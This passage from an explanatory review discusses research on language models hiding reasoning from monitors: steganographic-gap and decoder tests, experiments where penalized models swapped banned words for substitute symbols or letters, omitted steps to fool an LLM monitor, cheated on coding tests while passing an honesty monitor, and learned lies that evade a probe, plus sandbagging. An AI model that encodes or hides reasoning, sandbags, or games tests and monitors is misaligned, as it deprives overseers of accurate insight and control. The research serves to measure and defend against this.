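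A newer model isn't necessarily a better reader. When the researchers taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a cipher, uninformed readers based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on its successor, GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5 may have stricter safeguards.

The gap will be positive even when nobody has hidden anything if the uninformed reader is too weak to follow a legitimate argument. A positive gap alone therefore doesn't prove deliberate concealment. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several uninformed readers of different ability, because a gap that persists with the strongest of them is better evidence of a code.

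The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues encoded solutions to math and science problems in ROT-13, which leaves digits unchanged. When the task was to give the answer to the problem, the gap between the informed and uninformed readers was close to zero, because the uninformed reader could still follow the numbers. The gap rose sharply as more words were encoded when readers instead had to say whether the text mentioned being part of a test. A developer who tried only the first task would have missed the hidden remarks.

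Testing more tasks helps, but Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some message produces no gap on any of them and a positive gap on a task outside the list. They also prove that a message can be useless during the test and become useful once the informed reader learns a further fact. If the auditors leave that fact out of the test, the measured gap is zero.

An informed reader that understands the test could also sandbag, meaning deliberately perform badly when it has the text. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do convincingly. Ignoring the text would look suspicious, so the model would have to imitate the uninformed reader's performance, and the developer could keep that reader's identity secret. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it against a model that was trying to sandbag.

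### When an attack fails because of the decoder

Any test that uses a decoder can make a defense look better than it is. If the decoder doesn't recover the message, the defense may have removed it, the encoder may never have embedded it, or the decoder may have missed a message that is still there. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the last two cases by scoring the encoder and decoder individually.

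Three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote 7,200 texts with hidden messages, following six rules such as converting the message to binary or spelling it out in the first letters of sentences. Each model then tried to decode its own texts. A separate program, which knew the correct message, tried to reconstruct it from the text using a fixed set of methods. The program found the message in 168 of the 2,379 texts that the models had failed to decode, or about 7%. The real share could be higher because the program recognizes only certain patterns.

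Differences between decoders were much larger. The researchers gave all three models the same 158 texts, which hid messages in word lengths, with odd and even numbers of letters standing for binary digits. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts, which may have given it an advantage. A researcher who tested a defense on these texts with only Claude-Haiku-4.5 as the decoder might have credited it with stopping 157 messages, even if it had not affected the code.

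The weaker decoders mostly had trouble finding the hidden symbols. On a set of 72 texts with various codes, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 messages with the original instructions and 57 when told how to extract the symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30, and it recovered all 72 when the researchers supplied the correct symbols. A red team that reports failure after one attempt with an unaided decoder might therefore have succeeded with a few more sentences of instructions.

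Tailor and colleagues conclude that a fall in recovery does not show whether a defense removed the message or only made it harder to decode. They recommend checking what is still in the text both before and after applying the defense. Such a check covers only the patterns its designers thought to include. When Tailor and colleagues added patterns based on word lengths and initials, the share of Gemini's texts with a verified message rose from 42.8% to 71.0%, moving Gemini from last to first among the three models. Even then, 946 successful recoveries remained unexplained.

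Successful recovery can be misleading too. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message differed from the original by one letter. Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in 4. The messages were short English phrases, so Gemini probably corrected the changed letter as a spelling mistake. Roger and Greenblatt's test used random bit strings, which a decoder can't correct in this way.

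The relevant decoder for encoded reasoning is the model itself, but testing it with one prompt doesn't reliably show what it could read with a better prompt or more training. The steganographic gap has the same weakness, because a code can look harmless when the informed reader performs below its real ability.

### Detectors of bad intent

In all these tests, the researchers chose the hidden message, so they can tell when a detector wrongly lets a text through. Mistakes are much harder to identify in classifiers of misaligned intent, which judge whether an AI agent knowingly acted against its developer's rules.

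Suppose an agent writes a program that saves users' passwords in a readable log file, and its chain of thought mentions that it will collect them later. A classifier of intent ought to flag this. A red team trying to evade the classifier would start by deleting that remark. Without it, the password logging could just as well be a careless programmer's mistake, and if the classifier lets it through, even experts may disagree about whether the classifier was wrong. As the red team tries harder to avoid detection, more of its examples become ambiguous in this way, so we learn less about the classifier from the red team's successes.

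A monitor for harmful outcomes is easier to test because researchers can run the program in an isolated environment and check whether the passwords end up in the log, whatever the agent intended. The red team succeeds only if it causes a definite harm without being detected, so each success is a clear failure of the monitor.

Researchers could limit the red team to examples that a panel of experts unanimously considers deliberate. This would make the scoring reliable but leave out the ambiguous behavior that a careful deceiver would prefer. They could also train a model to have a known bad motive and see whether the classifier detects the resulting behavior. That would be expensive, and a motive trained into a model may affect behavior differently from one that arose by accident.

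Encoded reasoning avoids part of this difficulty. Researchers can test whether a model uses information that a monitor can't read, for example by altering the text. But neither channel capacity nor the steganographic gap measures whether the model intended to hide that information.

### What a pass shows

When a detector passes a red-team test, this shows only that one group of people failed to beat it with their skill, knowledge and effort. Some of the remaining uncertainty is statistical and easy to calculate. If a detector catches all 300 texts from an encoder, its miss rate for that encoder is probably below 1%, because a detector that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. But this estimate applies only to further texts from the same encoder. It can't be used to calculate the chance that the detector would catch texts from a different encoder, because a red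 team does not choose its encoders at random from all possible ones.

To judge a detector that passes a red-team test, readers need to know more than its detection rate. They also need to know what access the red team had, how long it worked, and whether its attacks were still improving when it stopped. If the best scheme got 1 bit per answer past the defense after a day and 4 bits after a month, there is little reason to treat 4 bits as the maximum. The red team should also show that its encoder and decoder work without the defense, as Roger and Greenblatt did by measuring capacity both before and after paraphrasing. Finally, it should retest its best scheme on new texts, because the top score among many schemes is usually due partly to luck.

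Applying the result to a model also assumes that the model is no better at encoding than the red team was. Roger and Greenblatt had reason to think so in 2023, when their programs could do things that GPT-4 could not, but the assumption becomes less plausible as models improve. Roger and Greenblatt also used a paraphraser only slightly weaker than the encoder, which may stop being realistic if the strongest model that developers can trust falls far behind the strongest one they use. The trusted model's paraphrases could then lose too much quality to be practical.

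Reinforcement learning can also try far more encodings than people can, and nobody has to think of them in advance. Roger and Greenblatt tested six schemes, whereas a training run of the size described earlier would collect 512,000 verdicts from a detector.

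## How penalizing detected reasoning selects for undetected encodings

A developer can start such a search for encodings without meaning to. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop reasoning about something, such as how to cheat on a test, and trains it with

reward = task score − detector penalty.

The formula rewards any change that lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the task score. One such change is to write the unwanted reasoning in a form that the detector misses, instead of dropping it as the developer hopes.

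### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model solves puzzles with two possible answers and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It produces three kinds of text. Plain reasoning is right 98% of the time, but the detector always flags it, which subtracts 0.5 from the score. Guessing is right 50% of the time and contains nothing to flag. Encoded reasoning is right 98% of the time, and the detector always misses it.

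| Kind of text | Starting share | Average reward | Difference from overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 89% | 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48 | −0.007 |
| Guessing | 10% | 0.50 | +0.013 |
| Encoded reasoning | 1% | 0.98 | +0.493 |

The overall average score is 0.89 × 0.48 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.487. Plain reasoning scores below this average, so training makes it slightly rarer and makes guesses and encoded text more common. On average, encoded text scores 0.493 above the overall average, about 38 times the margin for guesses (0.013). Training also reinforces lucky guesses, but discouraging unlucky ones nearly cancels that effect.

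Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Real training usually takes much smaller steps, but in the same direction. After 9 rounds, encoded reasoning has grown from 1% to 47% of the texts, about the same share as plain reasoning. After 20 rounds, it makes up more than 99%. Over those 20 rounds, the share of texts that the detector flags falls from 89% to less than 1% and accuracy rises from 93% to 98%, so a developer who looked only at these two figures would think the penalty had worked.

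A code doesn't have to be perfect to win. If a flag costs λ, a kind of text with accuracy a and flag rate d earns a − λd on average. Encoding therefore pays whenever

λ × (reduction in flag rate) > loss of accuracy.

With a penalty of 0.5, a crude code that is right only 80% of the time and is flagged 40% of the time earns a reward of 0.60, compared with 0.48 for plain reasoning. A smaller penalty still leaves an incentive to encode. At 0.3, plain reasoning earns 0.68, which is better than guessing, but perfectly encoded reasoning earns 0.98.

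### When no encoded text turns up

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If the model in the example never produces an encoded text, and starts with 90% plain reasoning and 10% guessing, the average reward is 0.482. Guessing earns slightly more than plain reasoning, so the model drifts toward guessing. Under the same simplified rule, the two become equally common after about 110 rounds. Encoded reasoning would have earned 0.98, but this has no effect on training because the model never writes any. Encoding could become more likely only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

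The rarity of encoded text matters almost as much. If one output in a million is encoded, a training run that collects 512,000 outputs has about a 40% chance of including at least one. If one in a billion is encoded, the chance is about 0.05%. Even if an encoded text does appear, a single success changes the weights only slightly, and the model may not produce another.

Researchers call this the exploration problem, and it affects reinforcement learning in general. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, notes that the starting model's distribution of outputs limits what training can explore. In simple grid-based games, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces several training failures to models that never tried the best strategy. Assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, and rewarding varied output did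 not reliably solve the problem.

A model can also learn a code in stages. If the penalty grows with the number of forbidden words, a text that replaces one of them scores slightly better than one that replaces none, so training can reinforce partial replacement. If the detector only passes or fails the whole text, the model gets no reward for replacing words until the text passes.

### Longer lists of banned symbols

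Skaf and colleagues tested this mechanism on three tasks, each with a string filter as the detector. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-weight model from Alibaba, multiplied two numbers, such as 234 and 789, and needed its chain of thought to break the problem into smaller steps. The researchers trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

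The researchers first banned only the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. They then banned seven strings, including "times", "by" and "prod", and the model switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. Finally, they asked a language model for possible substitutes and banned about 70 strings, and the model being trained switched to an unlisted character that looks like an asterisk but has a different computer code. The three runs took roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes on two graphics processors.

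Skaf and colleagues revised the filter after seeing each substitute, but the model could adapt again once training resumed. A person would have recognized all three substitutes immediately, since each has an obvious connection to multiplication. The multiplication sign also contributes little to a long multiplication, because most of the computation presumably happens in the digits. This task therefore shows how easily a model can get around a list-based filter, but it is weaker evidence that the model needed the replaced symbols to compute the answer.

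### A code for coin flips

The coin-flip task provides better evidence of that. The same model read which side a coin started on and whether each flip changed the side, then had to give the final side. The words for the two sides were the information it had to carry from one step to the next.

The researchers introduced the penalties in stages. For the first few training steps they banned nothing, so that the model could learn the task, because codes seemed easier to find once it could already solve the problem. They banned "Heads" and "Tails" from step 5, "Head" and "Tail" from step 10, and "H" and "T" from step 30. Strings in the later groups counted slightly less, which discouraged the model from going back to the earlier ones. If n is the weighted number of banned strings in a text, the penalty was

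1 − e^(−0.075n).

This penalty can never exceed 1, the reward for a correct answer. It is about 0.53 for ten full-weight strings and 0.07 for one. Removing the last string reduces the penalty about twice as much as going from ten to nine, so the model had a good incentive to remove them all. The researchers also subtracted 2 points from any response of 30 tokens or fewer. Otherwise, the model could have avoided the penalty by writing almost nothing.

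In the successful run, the model adopted "R" and "L". Other runs during development produced "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". Unlike the substitutes for the multiplication sign, these letters have no obvious connection to the words they replaced.

To find out whether the model used the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the beginning of its chain of thought themselves and let it continue. They tested four versions on 320 problems:

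| Beginning supplied to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no letter | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |

The second version shows that supplying a beginning did no harm in itself. In the last two versions, the supplied letter would be wrong in about half of the problems if the two sides were equally common. If the model continues from a wrong side after the first flip, every later side is wrong too, so complete reliance on the letter would give an accuracy of about 50%. The observed 55–56% suggests that the model recovered from roughly one in eight wrong letters.

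The test shows that the letters affected the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model couldn't track the coin internally. Schulz and colleagues point out that a planted error makes the text unusual, and that such a test reveals only whether the text or the internal computation determines the answer when the two disagree. In their experiments, some models recalculated the correct value when the error came within the first three or four steps, but none did when it came later. The first flip is therefore a demanding place to test for reliance on the text, and the model that Skaf and colleagues trained usually followed the false letter even there.

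### How hard the code was to find

Only one of the three six-hour runs in the main coin-flip experiment produced a model that avoided the penalty and solved the task. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the result shows that the code can emerge but gives little indication of how often it would.

To make success more likely, the researchers had tuned the training settings extensively, sampled the model's words with more randomness than usual, and rewarded variety in its output. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier account of the work, reports that most attempts stalled because the model either did not find a code or exploited a flaw in the monitor instead.

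Two further experiments suggest that finding the code was the main obstacle. The model learned faster and more reliably when a prompt told it to say "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. It also learned faster as Skaf and colleagues raised the share of ready-made, high-scoring texts in the training batches from zero to 10%. They describe the overall evidence for an exploration bottleneck as weak but promising.

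This is only partly reassuring, because a developer's model could encounter coded reasoning in its training data, in a prompt or in another model's output, and any of these might provide the first examples. In the third task, even an innocent formatting instruction had this effect. An early prompt asked the model to answer in lowercase, and the model began to write characters' names in lowercase as well, which got them past a filter that looked for capitalized names. The researchers then removed the instruction.

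### Encoding names that were never penalized

The third task tested whether a model that had learned to encode penalized strings would also encode strings that the penalty didn't cover. The model read short stories and answered questions about theory of mind, meaning what the characters knew or believed, such as where one character would expect another to look for a briefcase. Skaf and colleagues trained GenPRM-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training.

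Training penalized certain characters' names in the chain of thought. The test stories included other names that never appeared in training, so the model could not have learned a separate substitute for each one.

The researchers first rewarded the model with the sum of a score for correct answers and a score for avoiding names. The model wrote random words that weren't names, without attempting the task. The researchers then switched to a weighted harmonic mean, an average that falls to zero if either score does. They also used a KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs statistically close to those of its starting version.

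Early in training, the model almost stopped using names, and its performance on the questions dropped. Performance then recovered as the model began to refer to the characters in other ways, and its use of ordinary names settled at an intermediate level. The same thing happened in the test stories. The model began replacing the unpenalized names almost as soon as the penalties started, so it was not just memorizing replacements for the names in training.

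The researchers checked the test outputs by hand every 96 training steps. The substitutes they found included initials, nicknames, altered capitalization, Chinese characters and generic nouns such as "person". Some of these could serve as a code; initials, for example, usually distinguish one character from another. Others probably could not, such as when the model in some texts called characters "Raz" whatever their names were, or in others replaced names with unintelligible syllables.

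The drop and recovery in performance suggest that references to the characters were useful. But Skaf and colleagues did not report a test like the one for coin flips, so it is unclear which substitutes helped the model reach its answers. The model could also answer many of the questions before training, which left less room for the text to improve its performance.

The generalization is still the most worrying of the three results, because it means a developer cannot assume that a penalty will affect only the words it targets. Skaf and colleagues suggest that punishing something trivial, such as profanity, might teach a model an encoding that it later applies to dangerous plans. Their experiment shows only that the habit spread from some characters' names to others in similar stories, and those names form a well-defined category with an obvious common feature.

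### Larger models and stronger monitors

A string filter is about the easiest detector to evade, and models with 3 or 7 billion weights are tiny by 2026 standards. As of October 2026, no published replication of the coin-flip result with a stronger monitor or a larger model had turned up. Such a replication would have to show that a model developed a code to avoid a penalty, without a prompt that suggested encoding, and relied on it to reach its answers.

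Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, replacing the string filter with a language model. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights to solve simple equations while a 7-billion-weight monitor read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be right. The models earned extra reward for correct answers that the monitor had predicted would be wrong. The researchers also used the prompt to encourage the models to reason in various languages, hoping to elicit a code, but the monitor could read those languages.

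The smaller model learned to make the monitor reject almost every chain of thought, mostly by leaving out steps and doing them inside the network. The average response shrank from about 150 tokens to 100, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, because the model often got the omitted steps wrong. In the invented example, this would be a fourth kind of text, less accurate than encoded reasoning but much easier for the model to find.

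The model produced something closer to a code only when the researchers added a reward for reasoning that made its own answer more predictable. In three of five runs, the model misled the monitor by including false steps that it ignored when answering. In another run, the researchers had told the monitor to tolerate missing steps, so omission no longer worked well. The model then wrote heavily encoded text, but it could no longer solve the equations. In the fifth run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues conclude that omission was the models' default strategy and that encoding was unreliable.

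Work with larger models has mostly examined whether they can use a code when asked to. Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of the coin puzzle. The model almost immediately learned to reason in a code described in the prompt, and it also learned quickly when it had to devise its own. But when it had to hide the code in answers to ordinary math questions, and GPT-5-mini scored how suspicious those answers looked, only 69% of the encoded values were correct after 760 training steps, compared with 50% by chance.

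The same researchers found a sign that larger models explore better. In their packing problem, a solver tries several arbitrary combinations of items and can encode information in its choices. The prompt described the code, but the reward depended only on the final answer to the hidden puzzle. The 35-billion-weight model never did better than chance. The 397-billion-weight model reached 100% by step 30 and filled in the code correctly, although the reward didn't require this. It only had to discover a use for a code it was given, which is easier than inventing one under a penalty.

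Other results suggest that current models have little natural ability to encode hidden reasoning. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) prompted 34 models to solve one problem while appearing to answer another. Every model did worse this way, on every type of task, than when it wrote meaningless filler before answering. OpenAI reports that reasoning models have difficulty controlling their chains of thought even when told that someone is monitoring them, though larger models do somewhat better.

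Stronger detectors might also make evasion harder to learn. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a small experiment in which a model learned to exploit a weak classifier. With a stronger classifier, the same training settings produced neither illegible reasoning nor a successful exploit. The author warns that the model was weak, the training was short, and other settings might have succeeded.

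These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but they don't support any particular estimate of how often it would produce a code in a large model. Skaf and colleagues showed selection under conditions that favored it. In the later experiments, encoding became harder when it had to look innocuous or compete with simpler ways of avoiding the penalty. None of the experiments combined a strong model, a strong monitor, and a task that the model could not solve without writing out its reasoning.

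### Three reasons why a detector stops flagging anything

When a detector's alarms disappear during training, the unwanted behavior may have stopped, as sometimes happens. Or the model may have moved the reasoning inside the network or encoded it in the text. The detector can't distinguish these three cases.

A coding experiment by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model programming problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. The model could write a general solution, or cheat by writing code that worked only for the visible tests. They first trained it briefly on examples of cheating so that it would try both. They then rewarded it for passing the visible tests and for chains of thought that a monitor judged honest.

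Cheating declined for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps, then returned while the reasoning continued to satisfy the monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) repeated this training three times and examined the model that cheated most. That model cheated in 663 of 768 attempts on new problems, and the monitor flagged only 9 of those 663. The monitor flagged honest attempts at a slightly higher rate, 3 of 105.

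The reasoning seems to have been left out rather than encoded. Another language model graded final chains of thought from the original experiment and gave them the maximum score of 4 for readability, but only about 1.7 out of 4 for including the reasoning behind the answer. On two other tasks, some of the same loss of reasoning occurred even without a penalty on it.

Developers can distinguish the three explanations with two checks:

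| Explanation | Behavior on an independent test | Effect of changing the text |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior stopped | Absent | Not needed to explain the silence |
| The reasoning moved inside the network | Present | Behavior stays mostly the same |
| The reasoning is encoded | Present | Behavior changes to match the text |

The first check has to measure the behavior without relying on the chain of thought, as the hidden third test did for cheating. Some tasks have no such test. When Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had a model translate mathematical statements into a formal language, a program could check the translation's grammar, but no method was both easy to run and fully reliable for checking whether the meaning had stayed the same.

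If the behavior persists, the second check is to change the text, as Skaf and colleagues did with the coin letters. They knew which letters to change because they could read the code, but a developer who can't read it can swap whole chains of thought between problems or between models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* gave the cheating model the reasoning of a version retrained to cheat less. The cheating model's share of correct programs rose from 12% to about 48%, roughly what the retrained model achieved with its own reasoning. When the retrained model received the cheating model's reasoning, its share was only about 11%. The difference in the two models' results therefore came almost entirely from the text they wrote.

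A developer could compare a model before and after penalty training in the same way. If the trained model performs equally well with reasoning from either version, it probably does the important steps internally. If it needs its own text, and the earlier version can't use that text, the trained model has probably developed a code. A simple code like "R" and "L" could still go undetected, because the earlier version might work out what the letters mean.

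The effect of changing the text also depends on how hard the task is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes experiments on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers altered one reasoning step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Each model tended to ignore the altered step on problems that were easy for it and to follow the error on hard ones. A developer who tests only easy problems could therefore conclude that a model reasons internally, and miss a code it uses only when a problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down.

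## When training with a detector produces openness instead of evasion

When a model is trained with a detector, the detector sometimes stops flagging it because the model has stopped misbehaving. This happens when honest work earns more reward than the best concealment the model can find. Researchers have identified several conditions that make this more likely, and some have tried rewarding disclosure instead of penalizing whatever a detector flags.

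### The condition for honesty

An invented example shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose cheating always earns the full task reward of 1, while honest work succeeds a fraction q of the time. The developer subtracts a penalty L whenever the detector flags a text. Let t′ be the share of texts it flags when the model uses the best concealment that training can reach. Concealed cheating then earns 1 − Lt′ on average and honest work earns q, so honesty wins when

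q > 1 − Lt′.

When L = 1 and q = 0.6, concealment and honesty break even at t′ = 0.4. Training favors concealment at t′ = 0.3, where concealment earns 0.7, and favors honesty at t′ = 0.5, where concealment earns only 0.5.

This condition does not depend on the detector's success rate on the model's current texts. Suppose one detector catches 95% of a model's current cheating but only 30% of its best concealment, while another catches 70% and 50%. A developer who compared them on current texts would choose the first, and training with it would teach the model to hide its cheating.

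Easier tasks help. If honest work succeeds 80% of the time, t′ = 0.3 is enough. A larger penalty can help too, but it also costs honest work something if the detector raises false alarms. If the detector flags a share f of honest texts, honest work earns q − Lf, and the condition becomes

L(t′ − f) > 1 − q.

When the detector flags honest work as often as the best concealment, no penalty is large enough.

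The value of t′ depends on the training as well as the detector. A perfect code doesn't lower t′ if the model never writes it, and a KL penalty can outweigh what the model would gain from writing unusual text. During training, t′ can also fall as the model gets better at concealment. In the coding experiment where cheating declined for about 400 steps and then returned, honesty may have earned more reward only until the model learned what to leave out of its reasoning.

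### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how a detector's accuracy and the training method affect whether a model becomes honest or learns to evade the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful reply, and a deceptive reply that directly contradicts the background. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

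The detector was a probe on the original model's middle-layer activations, fitted to 5% of the data. Because it always used the original model's activations, a model in training could not evade it by changing its own internal state and had to change the wording of its replies instead.

Cundy and Gleave then simulated a developer who relies on inexpensive human labelers. These labelers prefer the lie to the truth about 73% of the time, but when the detector flags a reply, a more careful labeler checks it. An undetected lie earns 2 points, the truth earns 1, and a detected lie earns −1. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, lying earns 2 − 3t points on average, which is more than the truth earns when t is below one third.

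The researchers trained Llama models from Meta with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own outputs, here eight replies to each question. DPO is off-policy, meaning the model learns from ready-made pairs of replies instead of writing its own. It raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair.

With GRPO, more than 85% of replies were deceptive when the detector's true positive rate on the dataset was below roughly 70–75%. One model lied 93% of the time after training with a detector whose true positive rate was 57%, and another lied 8% of the time after training with one at 95%. With DPO, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model trained with DPO sees only ready-made replies and can't try new wordings and learn which score well.

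The result for the 57% detector shows why the detection rate on existing lies can mislead. A lie from the dataset would have earned 2 − 3 × 0.57 = 0.29 points on average, far less than the 1 point for telling the truth. The model lied anyway because it had learned to write lies that the detector almost always missed, which earn close to 2 points.

The reason a more sensitive detector led to honesty is less obvious. During GRPO, the model's replies were scored by a reward model trained to imitate the labelers' choices, rather than by the probe itself. Among 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 57% leaves the reward model 25,800 examples of successful deception to learn from, while one that catches 95% leaves 3,000. Cundy and Gleave suggest that with so few examples the reward model can't learn what distinguishes the lies the detector misses, although they doubt that this explains the whole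 effect. When they trained the reward model on the exact reward for each reply, the switch to honesty required a true positive rate about 15 points higher.

So the rate on existing lies can matter indirectly, by limiting what the model can learn. This protection would be weaker if a developer applied the detector directly to every output, as Skaf and colleagues did with their string filter. The model would then get an accurate verdict on each new wording, however few successful lies the original dataset contained. The 70–75% threshold may therefore be too optimistic for that kind of training.

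The KL penalty mattered most near the threshold. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies and a weak penalty, around 90% of replies were undetected lies, but deception approached zero as the researchers strengthened the penalty. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. Under the weakest penalty, every deceptive reply followed the same cautious template, with a few words changed to suit the question, so anyone who read several would have noticed.

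A KL penalty can keep a model honest only if the model was honest to begin with, as it mostly was in this study. Cundy and Gleave also question whether strong KL penalties are practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties.

Developers can make a probe more sensitive by lowering its threshold. When Cundy and Gleave allowed false alarms on 1% of truthful replies instead of 0.1%, the true positive rate rose from about 68% to 91%, and the models went from mostly deceptive to mostly honest. That improvement seems worth the extra false alarms, which would mean 600 unnecessary reviews instead of 60 for every 60,000 truthful replies. But to catch more than 99% of lies, the probe had to flag over 10% of truthful replies.

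False alarms can do more harm when nobody reviews them. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave penalized every flagged reply without checking whether it was true. Most models were still honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but deception increased again when it caught more than 90%. The researchers suspect that the penalized truthful replies gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacted to.

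The study used a single dataset, simulated labelers, and models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The replies contained no chain of thought, and the study did not separately measure how useful they were. It is good evidence that training with a detector can produce either openness or evasion, but the thresholds probably depend on the task and the model.

### Rewarding disclosure

In the training described so far, a model that revealed its misbehavior lost reward. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed this incentive in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They assembled 3,810 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair repeated the first and added something that might influence the answer. The addition could be new evidence, a suggested answer, a request to answer incorrectly on purpose, or a motive to deceive someone. For each pair, they specified a target answer that would show the addition had influenced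 the model.

One of their three methods was reinforcement learning with a large Qwen model as the judge. The judge examined the final answer to see whether it matched the target, and separately examined the reasoning to see whether it cited the addition as a reason and committed to the target. The reward combined the two verdicts:

| | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
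| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not match | −2 | 0 |

A model never gains by concealment under this scheme, because it would score higher by ignoring a bad influence than by following it and hiding that it did. But a model that deceives someone and says so in its reasoning scores 4 points, while one that stays honest scores 0. If the judge recognizes the disclosure with probability d, giving in to the influence scores 6d − 2 on average, so once d exceeds one third, the scheme rewards open misbehavior more than good behavior. A developer would need other training to make the model behave well, and that training might bring back the incentive to conceal.

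Fu and colleagues' other two methods trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had private instructions to explain how the addition affected its decision. In one method, the copy wrote examples for the model to learn from, and in the other, it scored the model's own reasoning token by token.

Fu and colleagues evaluated the results with three monitors that had played no part in training. They also had to allow for answers the model would have given without the addition. Suppose the model gives the target answer 80 times in 100 with the addition and 20 times in 100 without it, and the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 answers to the addition. The addition caused at least 60 of the 80. If it caused exactly 60, the monitor caught between 28 and 48 of them, or 47% to 80%. The researchers calculated a score from each end of this range by multiplying it by the share of nonmatching answers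 that the monitor correctly left unflagged.

With three models, three training methods and three monitors, there were 27 comparisons. The score based on the upper end improved in all 27, and the one based on the lower end improved in 26. The largest gains came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights:

| Monitor | Upper score before training | Upper score after training |
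|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.3 | 63.7 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 48.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.8 | 76.3 |

All three monitors assessed the same texts, yet the gain was more than three times as large with GPT-OSS-120B as with Llama3.3-70B, so how much more open a model has become evidently depends on the monitor. The gain was not largest with Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from tailoring outputs to one family of judges. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning improved the upper score by less than 6 points with every monitor, and by less than 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B.

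Other attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy have transferred less well. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the gains in earlier work as limited, inconsistent, and in some cases specific to the monitor. This may be because a yes-or-no verdict gives the model little guidance about how to change its reasoning.

Fu and colleagues did not test whether their models would remain open when told to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor. They also do not claim that the reasoning became a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. A model could learn to mention every possible influence in its prompt, including some that did not affect its answer.

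### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

A reward for disclosure doesn't have to involve a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In this case, it measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response earns

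log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log [average of p(answer | reasoning) over the group],

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose there are two responses, and the model would give the first answer with probability 0.9 after the first response's reasoning but only 0.1 after the second's. The average is 0.5, so the first response earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 in natural-logarithm units for a one-token answer. If both probabilities were 0.5, the reasoning would reveal nothing about the answer, and the reward would be zero.

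Anwar, Bakker and colleagues first added this reward to a task reward and a monitor's verdict. In the coding environment where the monitor's verdict alone had led to hidden cheating, the model unlearned the cheating. A judge gave the model an average of 2.6 out of 4 for including the reasoning behind its answer, compared with about 1.7 without the added reward. In a mathematics environment that accepted any negative number as correct, cheating never became established. When the task was to translate mathematical statements into a formal language, cheating became less common but did not disappear.

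A model might earn this reward without explaining anything, such as by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favored reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of texts with two or more copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter. A judge found explicit gaming in only about 1% of texts, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues conclude that current models don't generally exploit the reward. The increase in copying seems to justify a more cautious conclusion, since the model changed its text when told what the grader favored.

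A private code is a more serious problem. The reward depends on how well the model itself can predict the answer from the reasoning, so a code that only the model understands scores as well as plain English. In the equation-solving experiment described earlier, one run with this kind of reward produced heavily encoded text.

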